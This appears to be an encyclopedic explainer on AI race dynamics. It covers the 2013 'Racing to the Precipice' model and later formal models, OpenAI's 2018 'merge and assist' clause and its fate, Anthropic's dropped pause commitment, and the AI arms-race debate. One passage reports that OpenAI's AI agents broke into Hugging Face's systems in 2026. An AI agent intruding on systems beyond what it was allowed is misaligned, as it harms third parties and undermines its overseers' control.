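# The debate over racing and cooperation in AI, from the 2013 race model to 2025

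## What did the 2013 model of an AI race show?

An AI race is a contest to build powerful artificial intelligence first, in which a competitor may gain time by cutting safety work. Since 2013, researchers, company founders and government advisers have argued over whether AI developers will race in this way, and whether they could cooperate instead. Most of them have one of two goals in mind for the race. One is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined in 2018 as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The other is superintelligence, which means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

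A company can come second in an ordinary market and still make sales, as the second-best phone maker does. But the first developer of AGI might use it to speed up its own research until nobody could catch up, and a state in that position might gain military power its rivals could not counter. People dispute whether being first would bring that large an advantage. If it would, a developer has a reason to skip tests that would delay it by months, even though a failure could harm everyone.

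In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman turned this worry into a small mathematical model that later formal work still uses as a reference point. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, published the eight-page paper as a technical report in October 2013, and a journal version followed in *AI & Society* in 2016. The paper contains no data. Its model assumes that the first AI will be very powerful and that disaster becomes more likely as its builders skimp on precautions.

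### The set-up

The model has n teams. Each has a randomly assigned capability c between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If the winner's safety level is s, its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

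The number µ measures how much skill counts. Dropping all precautions adds at most 1 to a team's score, so a weak team can rarely take the lead by skipping precautions when µ is 4, but often can when µ is 1. Enmity, written e, measures how much a team loses when another team succeeds. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. Teams do not care who wins when e is 0, and a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster when e is 1. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

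In the 2013 model, the teams are assumed to reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing only its own. This equilibrium need not be good for anyone. If two evenly matched teams both take full precautions, each wins half the time and nothing goes wrong. If both halve their precautions, each still wins half the time, but half of all races end in disaster. They can get there gradually, as each team cuts its precautions slightly in response to the other.

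### How much safety the teams choose

In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The authors thought this was close to the state of AI research at the time, when people knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. All teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth se to it, since success comes with probability s either way and a rival's success pays e less. The reduction therefore raises the team's expected payoff by εse/µ. It also lowers that payoff by ε/n, because the team would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and its AI is now more likely to fail. The gain equals the loss when se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en), capped at 1.

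When each team knows its own capability x but nobody else's, its chance of beating all its rivals is (x/µ)^(n−1). At a team's best choice of safety s, the gain from cutting safety slightly equals the loss, which gives se(n − 1) = x(1 − s′), where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The straight line s = x/(en − e + 1) satisfies this condition, again up to a ceiling of 1. Below that ceiling, weaker teams take more risk than stronger ones.

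If every team knows every team's capability, only the two most capable teams matter. Let Δ be the leader's margin in capability and s its level of safety. To overtake the leader, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it concedes, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level of safety, because the runner-up would gain by overtaking if it chose a higher one. If Δ is at least e, the leader chooses full safety.

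The overall risk of disaster is the average of 1 − s over all possible capabilities, which the model assigns at random. The figures below are computed from the paper's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity e | Skill range µ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8.3% | 22.9% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 4.7% | 12.0% |
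| 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 4.0% | 26.5% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 77.8% | 66.7% |

With two bitter rivals and µ = 4, the risk rises from zero when neither team knows any team's strength to about 8% when each knows only its own and about 23% when both know everything. With µ = 1, the figures are 50%, 67% and 67%. Surprisingly, knowledge makes the race more dangerous in this model. A team that doesn't know either side's strength cannot tell whether cutting corners would change the outcome. A team that knows it is weak can see that recklessness is its best chance of winning, and two teams that know they are evenly matched can see that a small difference in safety would decide the race.

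Private knowledge is less dangerous than public knowledge when skill counts for a lot (high µ). With private knowledge, the reckless teams are the weak ones, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. The chance of that shrinks as 1/µⁿ. With public knowledge, the danger arises when the top two teams are close in skill, and the chance of that shrinks only as 1/µ. At low enmity and low µ, private knowledge can be more dangerous, as in the last row of the table.

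Adding teams raises the risk under no information and public information, but not always under private information. At e = 0.5 and µ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the private-information risk from about 4.7% to 4.0%, because the winner among five teams is seldom weak. The same change more than doubles the risk under public information.

### The remedies

Lower enmity reduces risk in every version of the model. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust between nations and groups, sharing technologies or discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging into joint projects. Mergers also reduce the number of teams, which usually lowers risk. OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project close to AGI, and start assisting it, resembles this remedy. Teams that trust one another might also agree to take more care than they would at the model's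 equilibrium. How much skill matters in the race depends mostly on the technology, but funders can steer research towards approaches in which risk-taking gives little advantage.

"Racing to the Precipice" gives tentative advice about information. It suggests that teams share more when capability matters little and enmity is low, and keep what they know secret otherwise. A footnote adds that secrecy can hinder trust.

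The model includes no mechanism for carrying out any of this advice. Enmity is an input, so the model can show that reducing it would help, but not how rivals could reduce it. Teams cannot sign agreements, inspect rivals or punish cheating. The model also assumes a single winner, a single moment of choice, the same level of enmity for every team, and no regulator. Later modellers have changed nearly all of these assumptions.

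### Changing the assumptions

In the 2013 model, the team with the best score always wins, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax both assumptions for a race between two states. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, state 1 wins with probability exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)), where m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 6, a state with a lead of 0.1 in k wins about 65% of the time. As m approaches infinity, the leader always wins, and the model gives the same results as the 2013 model with public information. More decisive races are generally more dangerous, because cutting corners raises a state's chance of winning by more.

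The outcome is worse if the loser can also cause an accident, because each state then gets less of the benefit of its own caution and takes fewer precautions. In the no-information case at full enmity, if winner and loser contribute equally to overall safety, each takes half the precautions it would take if only the winner could cause an accident (unless the cap at full safety applies). A company that finishes second can still have an accident, so on this point the 2013 model looks too optimistic. Emery-Xu and colleagues also let states differ in how much a disaster would harm them. A state that fears disaster more takes fewer precautions when its rival is careless than when its rival is careful.

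*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) replaces the single moment of choice with many periods in which two states learn about the technology. In each period, a state can deploy a powerful and risky version, deploy a tamer one, or wait until it understands more. In the 2013 model with public information, a narrow lead is more dangerous than a wide one. In the 2022 model, the effect of a narrow lead depends on enmity. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard holds back, and risk rises if it catches up. If enmity is high and the leader is within reach, the frustrated laggard cuts corners, and risk falls if it draws level.

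They also show, awkwardly for safety researchers, that making a dangerous version somewhat safer can tempt a state to deploy it instead of a less dangerous one, which can raise total risk. Past a certain level of safety, further improvements lower total risk. As in the 2013 model, more enmity either raises risk or leaves it unchanged.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) introduces a simple regulator. Developers race over many rounds and copy whichever strategy earns the most. Unsafe developers move v times as fast as safe ones, but they may be caught and lose a round's earnings, and they face a probability p of a setback that wipes out their winnings. In a short race for a large prize, everyone does better if all are safe when p > 1 − 1/v. Safe conduct spreads by imitation only when p > 1 − 1/(3v), a higher threshold, because an unsafe developer takes the whole prize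 from a safe one. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Regulation helps when p is between them, is unnecessary above 0.78, and does more harm than good below 0.33.

Han and colleagues reach that last conclusion by measuring welfare as the participants' average payoff. They find the same boundaries when the participants share the setback, but a disaster that also harmed outsiders would justify regulation even if it were much less likely.

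Whether real people behave as these models assume is mostly untested. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants who chose each round between a safe step of 1 and an unsafe step of 1.5 that added to their own risk of a setback. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%. Contrary to the preregistered predictions, participants were no more careful at 90% than at 60%, and their risk preferences did not predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis of 338 people, participants were more likely to choose the unsafe step if their opponent had done so in the previous round. That fits the small downward steps that Armstrong and colleagues imagined. The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe choices is weaker, because race position was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest regressions.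 Unsafe choices also put only the person making them at risk, so the experiment cannot show how people act when their choices endanger everyone.

The claim about the number of teams has held up fairly well. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms split scarce resources between speed and safety. Dividing the same resources among more firms leads them to favour speed and raises the chance that AGI, once built, ends in doom. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Consolidation, commitment devices and the entry of a cautious public developer help in some settings.

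Modellers disagree more about payoffs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race between countries as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing whatever the other does. It treats domination by a rival as an immediate danger and misaligned AI as a later one, so safety falls to a minimum. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) weighs catastrophe separately. If catastrophe outweighs the benefit of a risky win, self-interest can lead countries to a moratorium. Much of the disagreement is about how bad defeat is compared with disaster. The 2013 model called this quantity enmity, and algebra can't determine its value for Washington or Beijing.

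### Does knowing more still make the race more dangerous?

Of the main 2013 findings, this one has held up least well. Part of it still holds, because Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that a race in which nobody knows even their own capability is always at least as safe as one in which each side knows its own. But they regard such ignorance as a limiting case, since real states have some idea of how to build the technology.

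The comparison that matters for policy is between secrecy and openness. Public information is riskier than private information only when the race is highly decisive, meaning that luck has little effect on who wins. In the plotted example, with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, the riskier condition switches at a decisiveness of m = 6. When luck matters more, two states that know they are level gain little from cutting corners and both quickly restore their precautions, whereas under secrecy weak states keep taking risks.

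The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. The Soviet Union boasted of its intercontinental missiles without showing them, and the US Air Force privately estimated that there would be hundreds as early as 1959. The United States rushed to build its own. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues also give an example of the danger of openness, the public launch of Sputnik, which set off a space race between close competitors. They chose both cases to illustrate the model, so the cases are weak evidence for it.

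A deeper change comes from models in which rivals can respond to one another. In the 2013 model, teams learn how strong their rivals are, but they never see a rival slow down and get the chance to do the same, which is the information that matters most for an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that advance until each decides to stop for good. If each sees at once when the other stops, the technology never goes beyond a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see it and stop too. If the news travels slowly enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

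*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a second model, in which firms can speed up, slow down or pause at will while safety research advances at a fixed pace. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety research. When the risk is low, firms race. When it is high, keeping pace with safety is an equilibrium and unrestrained racing is not. In between, both are equilibria, so the firms face a coordination problem in which each would slow down if it could count on the other to do the same. For example, if a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate 2, a rival's progress lowers them at rate 1, and safety advances at half the top speed of development, then both racing and keeping pace with safety are equilibria at disaster rates between 0.5 and 1.

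Joint restraint can fail in the middle band if firms keep internal models hidden for too long, because a firm that races in secret builds a lead before its rival can react. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, perhaps through an outside evaluator working inside the company. In this model, the threat of renewed racing keeps firms restrained, whereas Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence scheme from 2025, would rely on the threat of sabotage.

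Some bargains may not require openness about capabilities. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a self-enforcing pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. This is the 2013 advice to share technology, with a way to enforce the exchange. When the rewards of being ahead are high, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals falls in a middle range.

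Learning sooner that a rival has stopped does not always help, either. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh also let each firm suspect that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. With little trust, both firms race to disaster in every equilibrium. With moderate trust, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first. Stopping at once becomes an equilibrium again only when detection is faster still.

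## What did OpenAI promise its rivals in 2018, and what became of the promise?

In April 2018, OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory and now the company behind ChatGPT, published a short statement of principles called the Charter. OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The promise is called the assist clause or "merge and assist".

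### What the promise would do in a race

When a close competitor withdraws, the leader has less reason to hurry. In the 2013 model with public information, the leader chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up and e is enmity. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 3.0, 2.8 and 2.4, and enmity is 1. The lead is 0.2, so s is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. If the second team withdraws, the lead grows to 0.6 and the risk falls to 40%. If the second team also helps, raising the leader's capability by 0.2, the risk falls to 20%.

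Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity, so their model doesn't cover a promise by one team alone. It is easy to extend by giving the runner-up its own enmity, e₂. The leader can then choose a safety level of s = Δ/e₂ without being overtaken, whatever its own enmity. With a margin of Δ = 0.3, the leader is limited to a safety level of one third if the runner-up's enmity is 0.9, but can take full precautions if it is 0.3. A one-sided promise can therefore make a race safer if the team that made it is behind and the leader believes it. The promise has no effect if that team is in front, because the team's safety level then depends on its rivals' enmity.

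### The weak points in the wording

OpenAI named nobody to judge whether a rival is value-aligned or safety-conscious. Presumably OpenAI would decide, with its own money and prestige at stake. The trigger also depends on a forecast, and OpenAI called the timeline to AGI uncertain in the same document.

The clause best fits a race in which one project is clearly ahead. If OpenAI and two rivals each had a better-than-even chance of success within two years, it isn't obvious whether OpenAI should assist one of them, or which. OpenAI also didn't define "stop competing". It might stop training new models but go on selling the old ones, or it might hand over its staff, computers and research. The rival would have to agree to the terms, and might not want a competitor's engineers near its most valuable secrets. The promise has no deadline, penalty or outside enforcer, so the leading project has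 little reason to rely on it when deciding how much care to take.

In the Charter's next section, OpenAI wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. This partly fits the assist clause. A rival gains little from a weak laboratory's help, and in the 2013 model with public information, a fourth-placed team makes no difference by withdrawing. But a laboratory that works its way to the front also shrinks the leader's margin. In the three-team example, the second team cuts the risk from 80% to 40% by withdrawing, but the risk would also have been 40% if it had never entered. Withdrawing therefore only undoes the harm the team did by competing, and any net benefit has to come from the help it gives afterwards.

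### When companies can cooperate on safety

A year after the Charter, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, named five conditions that make it easier for developers to cooperate:

- **High trust:** each developer expects the others to cooperate.
- **Shared upside:** all of them gain a lot if everyone develops AI responsibly.
- **Shared downside:** all of them lose a lot if nobody does.
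- **Low exposure:** a developer loses little if it is careful and the others are not.
- **Low advantage:** a developer gains little by exploiting the others' caution.

Suppose a company thinks its rival will be careful with probability p. Its payoff from being careful is a if the rival is careful too and b if it isn't. Its payoff from cutting corners is c if the rival is careful and d if it isn't. The company does better by being careful when p(a − c) > (1 − p)(d − b). With a = 4, b = 0, c = 3 and d = 2, it needs to be more than two-thirds sure that its rival will be careful. If something reduces the harm from being careful when the rival isn't, so that b rises to 1, that threshold falls to one-half. If c is greater than a and d is greater than b, the company does better by cutting corners however much it trusts its rival.

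If OpenAI's rivals believed the assist clause, two of these conditions would improve for them. They could trust OpenAI more, and they would risk less by being careful near the end of the race. OpenAI's own exposure would rise, because no rival had promised anything in return.

Askell and colleagues thought that misunderstandings cause part of the problem. People may focus on relative gains when absolute gains matter more, or believe that their interests conflict more than they do. They therefore recommended correcting such beliefs and arguing publicly for cooperation, especially between countries with different languages and cultures. That advice works only where the beliefs are wrong. If first place really is worth far more than second, better-informed rivals may cooperate less.

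Competition law is a further obstacle, since its purpose is to keep rivals competing. In *AI & Antitrust*, Hua and Belfield found significant potential conflicts between competition law and a range of cooperation proposals, from sharing windfall profits to assisting a competitor. According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), leading developers fear that working together would bring antitrust scrutiny, and Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, has asked regulators what safety coordination they permit. If OpenAI carried out the assist clause, one of the largest developers would leave the market by agreement with another, which would probably draw regulators' attention.

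### From the Microsoft deal to the restructuring

The clause was first tested in 2019, when OpenAI was negotiating a large investment from Microsoft. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described the episode in The New Yorker in April 2026, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the passage in *OpenAI #16*. Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, gave its chief executive, Sam Altman, a ranked list of safety demands with the assist clause at the top. Altman agreed to that demand. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any OpenAI merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud and got a colleague to confirm it. Altman says he does not remember this.

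Amodei, the clause's strongest defender, left OpenAI with several colleagues in 2020 to found Anthropic, which OpenAI might one day have to assist under the clause. He now runs Anthropic as a competitor to OpenAI, which is a reason for some caution about his account of the confrontation. The effect of the veto is also open to argument. It did not cancel the clause outright, because OpenAI could still stop competing and lend a rival its researchers without a merger. But it gave an investor with a commercial interest in OpenAI's success the power to forbid the most complete form of assistance.

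In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI still cited the clause as one of the arrangements meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. It added that AGI developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down "at critical junctures". The clause had some legal support at the time, because the operating agreement of OpenAI's commercial arm put the mission and the Charter's principles ahead of any obligation to make a profit, as *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General* explains.

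In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and approached Anthropic about a merger, as Reuters reported at the time. Amodei declined, and Altman returned within days. This is the closest OpenAI has come to joining a rival, but it came out of a leadership crisis, so it is poor evidence of how the company would act if a competitor were about to build AGI.

The clause nearly disappeared in OpenAI's next reorganisation. In December 2024 the company published a proposal, which did not mention the Charter, to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could have objected to the change, and each obtained a commitment about the Charter in October 2025. Under paragraph 4 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the new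 corporation must publish the Charter, described there as the principles it will use to carry out its mission. Delaware's condition, as Delaware News (2025) reported it, is slightly stronger, requiring the corporation to use those principles.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and several legal and policy advocates, welcomed the result as a renewed commitment to stop and assist. But it pointed out that the clause doesn't legally bind the corporation, because it isn't in the certificate of incorporation. The attorneys general can take OpenAI to court for breaking its agreements with them, which gives the clause some indirect protection. That protection is incomplete, because the California agreement doesn't list a change to the Charter among the corporate changes that need the nonprofit's approval.

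Another term could matter more, because it requires the corporation's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. If assisting a rival counts as such an issue, the directors could not cite the financial cost to investors as a reason to refuse. By September 2026 OpenAI had not said publicly how it interprets "safety and security".

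### Where the promise stands in 2026

On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published a new set of principles without the assist clause. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that the company expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This commitment is weaker than the 2018 one because it does not specify what would trigger it, and OpenAI would resume its own work afterwards instead of giving it up to assist a rival. Altman also promised to be open about when and why OpenAI's operating principles change, but he did not mention the Charter.

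OpenAI has not withdrawn the Charter. The software developer Simon Willison, who traced OpenAI's statements about AGI over time, found the Charter's text unchanged since at least March 2019. It was still on the company's website, including the clause, in mid-August 2026. The following month, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to confirm that it still holds to the clause and to describe any preparations for carrying it out. The group wanted the answers in OpenAI's first annual report on its mission, which the attorneys general also required.

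Some people think the time to act on the clause has already come. Altman wrote in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started", and Farrow and Marantz commented that this was arguably the point at which OpenAI might have to stop competing under the Charter. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* that by September 2026, OpenAI's leaders were openly talking about the arrival of AGI after releasing a model called GPT-6 Astra.

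These remarks make it hard for OpenAI to argue that AGI is still too distant for the clause to matter. But the clause also requires a rival that will reach AGI first and that OpenAI accepts as value-aligned, so the remarks don't establish that it has been triggered. If Astra or its successor is the first AGI, OpenAI owes nobody assistance. Until then, OpenAI could argue that the clause doesn't apply because it is ahead, and a company can usually find some measure to support that claim.

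### Promises to stop alone

Anthropic had made a different kind of promise in the safety policy it adopted in 2023, which was to pause development if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whatever its rivals were doing. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, reasoning that stopping alone would do little good while competitors pressed ahead. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, cited the decision in November when it organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", on the ground that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first.

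Some of the critics have worked at these companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, said both it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Curi and colleagues also quote Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI pursue the goals people intend. Hubinger supported Coxon's warning and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He believes Anthropic is trying its best, but said it has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

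Anthropic's argument is strongest if its rivals would not respond to a pause. It is weaker in the middle range of risk in Fudenberg and Koh's second model, because a company that drops its promise to pause takes away something its rivals might have relied on. But an unconditional promise to pause gives rivals no reason to reciprocate, and a promise that depends on their conduct might work better.

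A leading developer can accept a short delay without such a promise, though that is much less than giving up the race. OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026, after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and as Astra neared OpenAI's highest risk level for cyberattacks. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, according to Not For Private Gain.

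OpenAI now puts more weight on restraint that applies to everyone. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* (2026) called for an organisation that would let the world slow frontier development when necessary. In the same document, OpenAI lists building an automated AI researcher as one of its main goals and says AI may be doing a significant fraction of its research by March 2028.

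On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people in a post titled *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety techniques improved (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, and that every leading laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment. They also praised commercial competition for helping to prevent a concentration of power, whereas the 2018 promise would have had OpenAI leave the field to a single rival project.

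## Was AI already an arms race before 2022, and did calling it one matter?

By April 2018, when OpenAI published its Charter, people were using the phrase "AI arms race" for three different contests. Armed forces wanted AI for weapons, intelligence and command. Governments wanted their countries to lead in AI research and industry. A few companies, including OpenAI and Google's DeepMind, wanted to build AGI. These contests draw on some of the same chips and researchers, but evidence that one is under way is only weak evidence about the others.

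In security studies, an arms race usually means that rivals build up their forces unusually fast in response to one another. There was little sign of that in AI before 2022, although the contest between countries for leadership in AI was well under way by 2018. Companies were competing to build AGI, but there is no good public evidence that any government had joined them.

### The events behind the phrase

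In July 2015, AI and robotics researchers published an open letter against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. If any major military power pushed ahead with them, the researchers wrote, "a global arms race is virtually inevitable". They reasoned that such weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no rare materials, so other states and eventually terrorists could copy them cheaply. The letter was about weapons, not AGI or industrial leadership.

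Two events in 2017 gave the phrase a wider meaning. In July, China's government published a plan to make the country the world leader in AI by 2030, with an industry worth about $150 billion. In September, Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, told students that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world". He also spoke of threats that were hard to predict, and said that nobody should have a monopoly on the technology. Commentators mostly repeated the line about ruling the world, though it was a remark in a speech rather than a programme.

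In *AI Nationalism* (2018), the British investor Ian Hogarth collected evidence that governments were responding to one another. He wrote that sixty million people watched DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go in 2016, and that the Chinese military held workshops on what the result meant for command. South Korea announced $863 million for AI research, partly in response to the match. Chinese officials read the Obama administration's report on AI and thought they were behind. By mid-2018, France required government approval for foreign takeovers of AI companies, and the United States had blocked a takeover of the chip company Qualcomm.

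Hogarth called this an arms race mainly in a figurative sense, meaning a contest in which success depends partly on being stronger than a competitor. Most speakers used the term less carefully. In a 2019 Democratic presidential debate, Andrew Yang said that the United States was "potentially losing the AI arms race to China right now". According to Foreign Policy (2019), he cited as evidence China's access to data and its investment in research, which bear more directly on industrial leadership than on weapons.

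Military spending on AI was growing from a low base. The Pentagon asked for about $800 million for AI in 2021 and $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026). The 2021 figure was roughly 0.1% of the US defence budget, though such totals can miss AI work inside larger weapons programmes.

### How talk of a race could help to start one

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), the Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh worried that talk of an AI race could do harm whether or not it was accurate. They considered what might happen in three cases: people talk about a race that nobody is running, the talk accompanies the start of a race, or a race is fully under way.

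Talk of an arms race can make governments feel obliged to hurry, even if no race is under way. Questions about safety, fairness and public consent take time to settle, and a government that thinks it is behind has a reason to put them off. It may also start to treat foreign researchers as opponents. If countries then begin to race, each can cite the others' programmes as proof that its own is necessary. In a real race, developers have an incentive to cut corners on safety and governance, as in the 2013 model. Conflict also becomes more likely, because a state that fears permanent defeat may act before its rival gets too far ahead.

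Talk of a race could start one by eroding trust. Suppose a government, like a company deciding whether to cooperate on safety, does better by being careful only if it is more than two-thirds sure its rival will be careful too. If a year of speeches about a race lowers its confidence from 80% to 60%, it will start cutting corners on safety, even though neither the technology nor the rival has changed. The rival may notice and do the same.

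This argument works only if each side gains more from mutual caution than from exploiting the other's caution. In a prisoner's dilemma, the government would cut corners however confident it was that the other side would be cautious, so people who see the contest that way have little reason to worry about calling it an arms race.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had evidence that behaviour was changing. Research groups were competing for a small pool of talented people, and China had announced its goals. They only conjectured that the language of a race would itself cause more racing, since their short paper did not measure the effect of rhetoric on policy. That effect is hard to measure because leaders talk about races more when they already intend to compete.

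There is better evidence that companies found the language useful. In 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the US Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave the US behind Chinese competitors. Transformer presents this as an early case of a technology company using China to ward off regulation. The article draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it isn't independent support for his earlier warning. The testimony also doesn't prove that the argument changed anyone's vote, since Congress was already slow to regulate technology. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues more broadly that race talk weakens both domestic rules and international agreements, but several of its clearest American examples date from 2025.

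As alternatives to calling AI a race, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested presenting it as a shared project for the global good, and stressing the common interest in making it safe where failures could cost lives. But a government that accepts these descriptions may respond too late if a rival really is racing.

### What the security scholars disputed

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who studies how armed forces adopt inventions, thought the comparison with earlier arms races was misleading. He argued in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity or the combustion engine than a missile. The same image-recognition methods can tag holiday photographs and analyse video from military drones. He therefore expected many contests over particular uses, among many countries, rather than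 a single race between the United States and China.

Inventing a technology first doesn't guarantee a military advantage either. Britain's Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but at first saw it as a source of spotter planes for battleships. The Japanese and US navies turned carriers into mobile airfields and transformed naval warfare. Horowitz concluded that an AI leader could lose its position if its armed forces were unwilling to reorganise.

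How much a leader gains also depends on how easily others can copy it. Horowitz noted in *The Algorithms of August* (Foreign Policy, 2018) that private investment in AI in North America in 2016 was between $15 billion and $23 billion, more than ten times US government spending on unclassified AI programmes. If military systems rely on commercial methods, those systems should spread quickly and the first country to adopt them should gain little. The advantage would be larger if the key military uses came out of secret defence research, or if computing costs shut out all but the richest competitors. Computing costs have since become a much higher barrier, with American companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. Horowitz was writing about narrow AI, built for specific tasks, so his argument doesn't settle whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting lead.

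Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in *Killer Apps* (Foreign Affairs, 2019) that belief in an AI race was a greater danger to a country than falling behind, because it would push everyone to deploy unsafe systems. Such systems can harm the country that deploys them as much as its opponent. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he wrote that there was no AI arms race, but that military competition could still speed up warfare, weaken human control and lead states to skimp on testing.

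Before 2022, armed forces had more trouble fielding AI than limiting its use. Horowitz found that they had made only limited progress in integrating it and that many projects were at an early stage. Commanders also have reasons to reject unreliable weapons. But Scharre was warning about the later effects of believing in a race, and some officials have since adopted the reasoning he feared. Lawfare reported in May 2026 that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

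### The case for competing hard

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence took the opposite view about the main danger. Congress created the commission in 2018, and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired it. The commissioners warned in their final report, in March 2021, that China had the talent and ambition to overtake the United States in AI within a decade.

The commissioners expected AI to improve almost everything a state does, including cyber defence, intelligence, scientific research and manufacturing. A country that fell behind would therefore lose both military and economic power, and could struggle to recover as talent and investment moved to the leader. The leader would also influence how other countries used AI, and they feared that China would spread its methods of surveillance and censorship. If they were right, American restraint would help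 a government they trusted less, and the contest would continue anyway.

The commissioners called for more federal research money, a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial suppliers, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. They wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chip manufacturing. They also asked for more rigorous testing of military AI, which partly answers Scharre's concern, although testing is hard to expand as fast as spending.

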